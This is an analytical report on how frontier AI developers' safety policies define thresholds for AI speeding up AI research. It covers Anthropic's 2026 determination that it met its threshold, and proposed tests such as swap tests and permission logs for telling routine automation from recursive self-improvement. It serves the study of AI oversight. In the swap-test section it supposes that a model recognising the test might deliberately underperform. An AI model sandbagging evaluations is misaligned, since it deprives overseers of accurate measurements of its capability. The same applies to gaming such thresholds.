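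The baseline has also varied. The 2024 policy estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, which put the trigger at roughly 1,000-fold in a year. The current policy uses a ninefold figure, though only as an illustration. The choice of baseline matters because 81-fold growth in a year is double the pace of ninefold growth but only 1.2 times the pace of 35-fold growth.

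On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the lower of the two 2025 levels. It added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced both levels with the single test of doubled progress.

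The main duty attached to the lower level survived. It required Anthropic to make a case that its models would not pursue harmful goals of their own, and the February policy has a separate entry for models in a position to commit serious sabotage. But Anthropic lost an early threshold. The February policy suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, and the entry-level researcher threshold at least came earlier.

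In the July revision, Anthropic settled a question that also applies to the AutoML years, which is whether AI counts as speeding up progress when it only prevents a slowdown. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, so that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate, and AI has kept it at the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but the trend looks unchanged. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because AI might simply keep offsetting the growing difficulty and the trend would continue as before. In the policy, Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

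Anthropic's decision is reasonable as a guard against runaway AI progress, but it has a drawback if the worry is that people no longer understand or control the research. A company could hand over most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold by the acceleration route, as long as progress continued at a constant pace. It would not cross by the replacement route until the models could do the work of all its researchers.

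### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, for which OpenAI gives two signs. The leading indicator is an agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months.

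A company would normally reach High well before it doubled its pace of progress, which is what Anthropic's acceleration route measures. High depends only on how much help researchers get, and researchers with excellent assistants can still have to wait for experiments to finish.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress at five times the old pace. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of $9^5$, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. If "several months" means three, a company would make fifteen months of ordinary progress while it waited for confirmation. OpenAI itself calls the indicator lagging. An early warning would therefore have to come from judging whether an agent was superhuman, and the framework sets no number for that.

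Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic's policy and dropped its figures. The first version, from May 2024, described a model that could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, this would double the pace of overall progress. An early 2025 version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Under the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. This version gives no number for "substantially", and because the model must already have been used this way, the threshold cannot trigger a warning based on expected acceleration.

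Google DeepMind's other level, automation, covers a model that can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. If "any team" means at least one team, a model that took over the work of a small group tuning chip software would qualify. If it means every team, the level is close to Anthropic's replacement route, although it is stricter about cost.

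### A red line and a bill

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines at an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

This red line is about control, so applying it doesn't require measuring progress. However, it does not specify what people have to approve. An engineer who starts an architecture search approves the project, but not each of the thousands of networks that the program then designs and trains. If approving the project is enough, a company whose staff sign off on every project never crosses the line, however fast its AI improves. If people have to approve each new system, AutoML crossed the line long before 2024.

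In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law. *Reason* magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress.

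Traits are easier to test for than pace, because a tester can examine one system without measuring the whole field or agreeing on a baseline. But the definition of each trait alone then has to separate routine tools from dangerous ones. A trait defined as the ability to improve other AI systems, for example, would fit the program Bengio and colleagues used to search for learning rules in 1994.

### Five cases

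The table below applies these definitions to the search that Zoph and Le ran in 2016, Google's tuning service Vizier, the learned optimiser VeLO, the coding system AlphaEvolve and Anthropic in November 2026. A false alarm means the rule triggers for a system that did not noticeably speed up the field. The last row uses the plainest version of a ban on self-improvement, though an actual law would presumably define its terms.

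| Definition | 2016 search | Vizier | VeLO | AlphaEvolve | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: does all the work of an entry-level researcher | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| Anthropic, February 2026: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026: replaces all research staff | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026: doubles the pace | No | No | No | No | Yes, by its own determination |
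| OpenAI, High | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | No | No | No | No | Yes, if a doubling is "substantial" |
| Google DeepMind, automation | No | No | No | No | Unclear ("any team") |
| Beijing red line, approval of each project is enough | No | No | No | No | No (possible miss) |
| Beijing red line, each new system needs approval | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Yes |
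| Ban on "AI that builds better AI" | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Yes |

The four older systems fall well below the company thresholds. They do not meet thresholds based on replacing people because each did one narrow job. The 2016 search trained 12,800 networks, more than any researcher would have had the patience to train, but it could not have written its own training code or chosen image recognition as a problem worth studying.

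None of these systems would have triggered a threshold based on pace, because none came close to the necessary gain. To turn a year of ninefold progress into one of 81-fold progress with everything else unchanged, a discovery would have to make training another nine times as efficient. By comparison, AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

VeLO is a better test because its inventors made a much larger claim. They reported that it was more than four times as fast as tuned Adam on about half of their 83 tasks. If someone in 2022 had assumed a fourfold gain for every model, effective compute in Anthropic's example would have grown $9\times4=36$-fold that year. Progress would then have been $\ln 36/\ln 9\approx 1.6$ times as fast, so even this very generous assumption falls short of a doubling. A rule based on overall progress is therefore fairly safe from exaggerated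 claims about a single method. A rule that triggered whenever AI made some part of training twice as fast would have produced a false alarm, and independent testers took a year to show that VeLO did not perform as claimed.

The two versions of the Beijing red line give opposite answers, but each gives the same answer for all five cases, so neither distinguishes a tuning service from a company that is automating its research. This doesn't count against the red line as a rule about control. Its purpose is to keep people in charge, and a tuning service that trains thousands of small networks on its own makes decisions that nobody reviews, even though it may be harmless. To warn of acceleration, the red line needs to define approval, and probably also to cover only systems above a certain ability.

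Most of the entries for Anthropic rely on measurements from earlier sections. Anthropic probably reaches OpenAI's High level, because its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, and even sceptical estimates of their productivity gain are well above what 2024 tools provided. It probably does not reach Critical, because METR would not be surprised by progress at three times the historical pace but gives no sign of believing it is five times. Agents also match human experts on small research tasks but have not yet invented new methods, so they fall short of a superhuman scientist. As for replacement, Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people.

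Four of the cases clearly shouldn't trigger a threshold, so they can expose a rule that is too broad, as the plain ban is. Only one, Anthropic's acceleration, plausibly should, and nobody yet knows whether it will turn into the runaway that the thresholds are meant to anticipate. The AutoML record therefore can't show that any of these rules would trigger early enough.

### The trouble with the baseline

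Much of the uncertainty about Anthropic's threshold comes from the phrase "in the absence of significant AI contributions". To know whether progress has doubled, the company has to find a period when AI did not contribute significantly to research, but the policy does not define "significant".

On a literal reading, such a period may not exist. Automatic tuning has matched experts since 2012, before Anthropic was founded, and the company has used its models to judge training answers for later models since 2022. Anthropic surely does not mean to count a tuning program as a significant contribution. But the natural way to exclude it is to say that it did not visibly change the pace, and to establish that, somebody has to separate AI's effect from everything else. That attribution problem has to be solved to choose the baseline, and the rule's next attribution problem can't be stated until the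 baseline is chosen.

METR compared the latest progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude to write code in 2025. If that help was significant, the period does not qualify as a baseline, and Anthropic would have to use an earlier one, when progress was probably slower. That would make a doubling easier to reach. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025. If three earlier generations improved faster than the average for METR's period, the policy requires the company to double that faster rate.

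The older wording specified the years 2018–2024, so it did not have this problem. Its problem was that few current models or tests go back to 2018, and Anthropic was founded only in 2021.

The other half of the comparison, "the rate we'd expect", could mean the rate Anthropic would expect today without AI's contribution, or the rate it would forecast from past trends. Whether the threshold is met can depend on which meaning is used. METR's estimates are that the pace doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculated that these estimates imply AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic would therefore have doubled its historical pace, but AI would not have doubled the pace relative to a world without it. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate for AI to have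 doubled it in that second sense.

The policy also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. That condition would be almost pointless under the stricter reading, in which the comparison already requires AI alone to have doubled the pace. But the grammar allows the stricter reading, and Anthropic's public statement in August used a comparison of that kind.

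The words "plausible" and "substantially" make the condition about causes much easier to meet than the condition about pace. An analyst only has to show that AI could well have caused a large part of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI's share is 80%, and Tadepalli argues that it is somewhat under half. The difference may not matter for this threshold, though it matters a great deal for forecasts. That seems right for an early warning, which would come late if it had to wait until the cause was beyond doubt.

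### From "not yet" to "met"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed about the level of risk but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR had also seen nonpublic material, and a reader with only the report could not have reached the same conclusion from the evidence in it.

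The next risk report appeared on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed.

Anthropic was also running out of tests hard enough to measure progress. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, was noticeably better than the company's best public model at many internal tasks. Staff used both models heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. When a model already passes nearly everything, its successor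 cannot score much higher. A flat result may then mean that progress has stopped or that the test is too easy to show it, and the second is more likely if staff find the new model more useful.

This is a serious weakness in any threshold that relies on a fixed set of tests, and one reason to use an index that combines many benchmarks, since harder tests can replace exhausted ones. Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up also rose through the autumn. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 times from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's estimate of 1.9. Some of this rise came from more data about the same period rather than faster progress, so a company that checked its threshold only once, in September, would have got a lower estimate than one that waited for more models.

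On 2 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic added to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, written for the Chinese news site DoNews, that Anthropic had not determined that any current model met the threshold and was still evaluating the data. It had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

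A prospectus is useful evidence because a company can be sued for leaving out a material risk, but it is also a sales document. According to the DoNews report, the disclosure supports Anthropic's claim to a technical lead while warning investors that safety constraints could slow its business. Anthropic therefore had both legal and commercial reasons to mention acceleration, so the filing is stronger evidence that the company took the possibility seriously than that the acceleration had a particular size.

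Three days later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's pace together with its review of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with them. Both judgements can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which a company can cross while its models are still weak enough, or its safeguards good enough, to keep the risk low.

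Cotra went further the next day and concluded from METR's report and the policy's text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra summarises the rule as a doubling, plausibly because of automation, of the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. METR's central estimate just about meets the rule as summarised. The summary leaves out the comparison with "the rate we'd expect", which the stricter reading depends on. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were among the redactions.

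Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff also had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher thought the largest factor was probably hiring, which the policy explicitly excludes. Another said that people used to skip experiments that would have taken a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them with AI's help. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, replied to METR that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

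*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a second amendment to the prospectus, on 10 November, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

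Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Under the policy, Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling, and the word "expect" let the company declare the threshold met before any single model had clearly crossed it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording would not have permitted this, because it requires that the acceleration has already happened.

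The July policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet. This uncertainty affects Anthropic's promises about competitors less, because they also cover a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop".

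Those promises are narrower than a general commitment to pause. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have made such a case, it commits to matching their safeguards and to delaying until it can. In any other situation, Anthropic decides whether to delay. Its other plans at this threshold include ambitious security projects and detailed logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic recommends stricter measures, such as security against the most capable states, for the whole industry, but says it cannot promise to meet them alone.

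Anthropic made its determination on 10 November, nearly four months after 15 July, the date of the models that METR thought might already have crossed the threshold. METR estimates that the length of task AI models can complete roughly doubles in that time. Anthropic's private report in August had already put its central estimate just below two, so the delay had little to do with a lack of data. Because the estimate was so close to the threshold and its error range extended well to either side, the outcome depended on how the company interpreted a few undefined words, and on who had the authority to interpret them. The policy gives that authority to Anthropic's chief executive and to McCandlish.

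## Proposed ways to tell routine automation from new research capability

The AutoML record most supports one of six tests that might tell routine automation from a new research capability, though few researchers run it. The test gives an old system and its improved successor the same starting point and computing power, then checks whether the successor finds better improvements. Measuring overall progress would also have classified AutoML as routine, but it gives no warning until progress has already sped up.

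| Test | Classical AutoML | Research agents in late 2026 | Who could run it | When it would warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the options and the goal? | People set both | Agents choose many options, people set most goals | The developer, or an auditor with its logs | Earliest |
| Does it beat a fair baseline at equal compute? | Sometimes | Often untested | Anyone with the code and enough computing | Early |
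| Do the gains hold at larger scale and on new tasks? | Sometimes | Sometimes | At the largest scale, only the developer | Weeks to months after a discovery |
| Does it replace human work? | A small part | A growing part | The developer | While the work is changing |
| Is the improved system better at the next improvement? | No | Newer models are, on short tasks | The developer, or outsiders for public models | Before the overall pace changes |
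| Does overall progress speed up? | Not visibly | About twofold at Anthropic | An evaluator with inside access | Late |

### Who sets the options and the goal

In classical AutoML, people list the options the system can try and choose the score used to compare them. A tester can ask how many of these choices a newer system makes for itself. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues grade systems by who checks each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, a program scores the changes, and people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

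This scale does not separate old systems from new ones. Zoph and Le's 2016 search had people on the loop, and so do nearly all the systems in the survey. A harmless tuner that adjusts a product every night and installs the winning settings without review would count as a closed loop. The survey therefore reserves the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for closed loops that can also change their own evaluator, which classical AutoML systems could not do.

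The survey's closest published example of a closed loop is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it chose data and training recipes, launched the runs and decided what to keep, with no human involvement. Its result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, placing eighth of about 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score kept reaching new highs while the external one stayed flat, and began treating a high internal score as a warning sign. Even this system was bounded, because people set its objective and search space.

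Huxiu's 2026 Chinese essay *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts to build itself") proposes a similar scale with five levels and attaches safeguards to it. The last column applies the levels to systems from earlier sections.

| What the AI does | Proposed safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary help with research | None | A coding assistant |
| 2. Optimises for a fixed goal | Isolation and logs | The 2016 search, Vizier, VeLO |
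| 3. Forms hypotheses and changes structures | Limited resources and permissions, compulsory outside tests | Karpathy's autoresearch |
| 4. Does most of the research | A special licence and continuous audits | Possibly Anthropic's systems |
| 5. Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, and international evaluation of every experiment | None |

Tuning rightly stays at level 2 however well it works. But level 3 would require outside tests even for a hobbyist running autoresearch on one GPU, because the levels ignore scale. The essay also proposes four "gates", one of which splits up the research process so that no single system can propose, make and judge a change.

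To apply a test of this kind, a developer needs records of what its AI systems are allowed to do and which decisions they make. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research. It describes lists of AI permissions and records of AI use in high-stakes decisions as among the easiest for companies to start with. The permission lists can give the earliest warning, because a company has to grant a permission before a system can use it.

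They are also easy to game, because a company can keep a person nominally in charge who approves everything. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with AI running experiments under human direction. A person who chooses each experiment has far more control than one who writes a single sentence a week, but both would appear in the records as human direction.

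Such records also don't show whether a system could set goals well if people let it. The survey suggests a benchmark that would give systems deliberately outdated or badly specified goals and score them on whether they notice the problem. As of July 2026, nobody had built one.

### Beating a fair baseline

Random-search studies of AutoML showed that search methods often look clever only because nobody compared them with a simple alternative. For a self-improving system, simple alternatives include taking the best of many independent attempts and running an unchanged improver for the same number of trials. Anyone with the code and enough computing power can make these comparisons soon after the original result.

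A loop can appear to improve through luck alone. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out how often this would happen if none of $N$ proposals were any better than the starting system and their scores differed only by chance. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of apparent improvements is therefore

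$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i},$$

which is 4.2 for 99 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000. For the 700 experiments in Karpathy's two-day run it is 6.1. The agent found 20 improvements, so luck is an unlikely explanation for all of them. The formula is only a rough guide, because real experiments share validation data and their errors are not independent. A developer can get a better estimate by running the same loop with shuffled feedback and counting the improvements it still reports.

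Beating random search is a poor threshold because Hyperband, an ordinary tuner, would have met it in 2016. The test is useful for discarding weak claims before applying other tests. The usual way to game it is to leave the baseline untuned. With language-model agents, a developer can also fail to count the compute that the agent uses to think.

### Larger scale and new tasks

A tester can also repeat a claimed improvement on a larger model, or on tasks that played no part in the search. Failing this test is a good reason to doubt the claim, and VeLO would have done badly on large models. But passing is not a sign of a new research capability, because NASNet's cells would have passed and NASNet was routine automation.

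Researchers who study self-improving systems often skip this check. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used for any selection, and 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked each outcome independently. The true figures are probably lower. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and in a random sample that a person also classified, the figures were 45% and 14%. Where the person and the assistant disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases.

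New tasks don't help much if the new grader makes the same mistakes as the old one. Suppose that a search raises a judge's bias in favour of its outputs by $\Delta b$, and that the final grader shares a fraction $\lambda$ of this bias. On average, the measured gain then exceeds the true gain by

$$\lambda\,\Delta b.$$

If a system gains 10 points by writing longer answers because its judge is biased toward length, and the final grader is half as biased, 5 points of false improvement remain. A developer who wants a good result can pick a grader that shares the judge's bias, or use the final test to choose between versions without disclosing it. Outsiders can check small models, but only the developer can repeat an experiment at the largest scale.

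### Replacing human work or adding to it

Google's tuning service replaced some manual tuning, but it also ran millions of trials that nobody would have run by hand. Distinguishing work that replaces human effort from work that adds to it requires measuring what people do. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing, and what share of its research spending goes to capital, such as computing, rather than staff.

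AutoML's history shows why no single metric is enough. The 800 GPUs in Zoph and Le's search raised the capital share of that project without replacing anyone, and training a larger model has the same effect. Headcount can understate automation, because a fast-growing company may keep hiring while AI takes over more of each job. Time records are more informative, but they take more effort to collect, and a company can relabel the work. Chan and colleagues recommend combining the metrics. For example, they would be concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work.

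Most of this data is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They also want outside researchers to estimate headcount and computing from public sources.

A threshold set at complete replacement could trigger too late. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. Partial replacement gives an earlier warning but is harder to define.

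These records would also reveal the "oversight gap", which measurements of pace miss. Chan and colleagues define it as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check results and by leaving detailed logs, but it can also widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or by taking away the hands-on work that teaches them to spot errors. If the gap widens, a company could lose control of its research even if its models improve no faster than before.

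### Whether the improved system is a better improver

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and then using the improved version to make further improvements. Classical AutoML does not meet the second condition. AlphaEvolve comes closer because it used Gemini models to help cut Gemini's training time, but a 1% saving hardly makes a system "meaningfully more capable". The definition gives no number, so it cannot settle closer cases.

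The institute expects recursive self-improvement to arrive gradually, through better models, tools and ways of coordinating agents. It sees no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same language model can be a coding assistant in one and run a whole training loop in another.

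The obvious experiment is the comparison at the start of this section, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test. Better results over time are not a substitute for this test. Suppose two versions of a program both score zero, and any improver, old or new, can raise version A's score by 0.1 and version B's by 0.8. If the old improver is used only on A and the new one only on B, the new one will look eight times as good even though the two are equally good.

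Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 used identical starting points and matched budgets. Many of the others let the improver change in one run and froze it in another. That comparison shows whether changing the improver helps over a whole run, but it can't show which improver is better, because the two are soon working from different starting points.

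TasteVal comes close to a swap test for language models. On the same four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 used compute about eight times as efficiently as Opus 4.5, so the newer model was clearly better at making improvements on tasks of that size. But the tasks did not include building the next Claude, and the result does not show how much of the newer model's skill came from AI.

That last gap matters for AutoML too. A later version of Google's Vizier might well beat an earlier one in a swap test, but Google's engineers made the improvements. A threshold based on this test should therefore also require that the older system did much of the work of producing the newer one. To claim that improvement compounds, a company would have to repeat the test over several generations and find growing gains.

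A developer could run a swap test on each new model before using it for research, so the test would give a much earlier warning than tracking overall progress. Outsiders could run the test on public models. A developer could hide a gain by choosing a starting point with little room for improvement or by giving the new model poor tools. A model that recognised the test might also deliberately underperform, so testers would need to compare the result with the model's performance in ordinary work.

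### Whether overall progress speeds up

A threshold based on overall progress is the hardest to trigger by accident, because a search can beat a weak baseline or exploit a flawed grader without speeding up the field. Overall progress is also the measure closest to the concern that motivated the thresholds.

Its weakness is delay. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026. By then, as Bot Mutiny notes, the company had made about two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one year. AI was probably not the only cause of the early acceleration, so not all of that year was a missed warning, but outsiders had little evidence to judge by. The think tank IFP reports that as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a new, higher trend with its Mythos models.

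A company could avoid crossing the threshold by choosing a fast period as the baseline or by leaving its strongest internal models out of the data. A company that wanted to impress investors could do the reverse. An independent evaluator makes both harder, but only if it can disclose that information was withheld from its report. METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended significantly on it.

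IFP proposes thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. When research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. A false alarm would interrupt useful work, so the accuracy of detection matters as well as its speed.

### The case that there is no break

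One view is that researchers have always automated whatever they could check, and that language models only extend the list. *MetaRSI / RSI2* provides some support for this view. It compares 22 domains and finds that self-improvement loops appear where a machine can check the results, not simply where models are good at the work. In five domains, models are already competent but there is no such check.

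If this is right, a threshold based on methods will keep going out of date. A program that could rewrite any part of its own search space would have sounded like a break with the past in 2017, but in March 2026 one such agent only tied with a tuner from 2011 at improving a small model. On this view, a threshold should measure how fast AI improves, regardless of how the research gets done. IFP adds that even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend.

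The MetaRSI paper says its account would be refuted if more capable models produced more self-improvement loops even among domains that are equally hard to check, because ability would then matter in its own right. People who want only outcome tests should change their minds if a company's oversight gap grew dangerously wide while its pace of progress stayed normal, or if progress sped up too quickly for anyone to act on the measurement.

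### The case that research agents differ in kind

The opposing argument is that research agents take on new kinds of work as their language models improve, including work that nobody listed in advance. IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety where Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days. Two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. The experiment covered only one problem and two people, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but no classical tuner could have attempted the task.

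If each gain makes the next one easier, a threshold set at a measured doubling may leave little time to respond. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra makes a similar extrapolation to superintelligence, provided the acceleration compounds. People who share this concern prefer early signs, such as swap tests and records of which decisions AI is allowed to make.

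Those forecasts would be wrong if Anthropic's pace were still about twice the old rate in late 2027, despite much better agents and no shortage of computing, because the acceleration would not have compounded as the extrapolations assume. Swap tests in which each generation gained less than the last would also be evidence against compounding. Evidence that new computing caused most of the 2026 acceleration would weaken the claim that warnings from outcome tests have already come too late, but it would not show that agents are just better tuners.

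### The case that a closed loop is not near

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that current progress leads to a closed loop of self-improvement. Developers train models by rewarding answers that a machine can check, then test them on similar tasks. Rising scores in code and mathematics therefore don't show that a model can choose a research direction. Salvaggio also argues that many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas.

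Salvaggio's best evidence is a summer 2026 study in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they chose hypotheses badly, made poor use of feedback and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed. The graders knew the questions unusually well, though they may have favoured approaches like their own. A-Evolve-Training is a partial counterexample, because it detected that its score had become misleading and changed course.

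The survey by Chen and colleagues presents the sceptics' case more formally. Models that train only on their own outputs tend to get worse, limits on computing may prevent runaway growth, and current systems lack the judgement to select good problems. The first argument has limited force for AI research, since every experiment brings in new information from outside the model. The evidence on judgement comes mostly from public systems, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can see companies' most advanced work only through what those companies publish.

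A sceptic can accept all of this and still believe METR's estimate. As the survey points out, none of the theoretical limits applies to AI that speeds up research while people choose the direction. Doubts about a closed loop are therefore no reason to reject a threshold based on pace.

Chen and colleagues write that a system that can reliably judge open-ended research directions would most weaken the sceptics' case. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests this ability only indirectly, by measuring a model's agreement with experienced researchers. A stronger test would be to carry out both the model's preferred projects and the researchers' own, with equal computing for each set, and compare the resulting discoveries.
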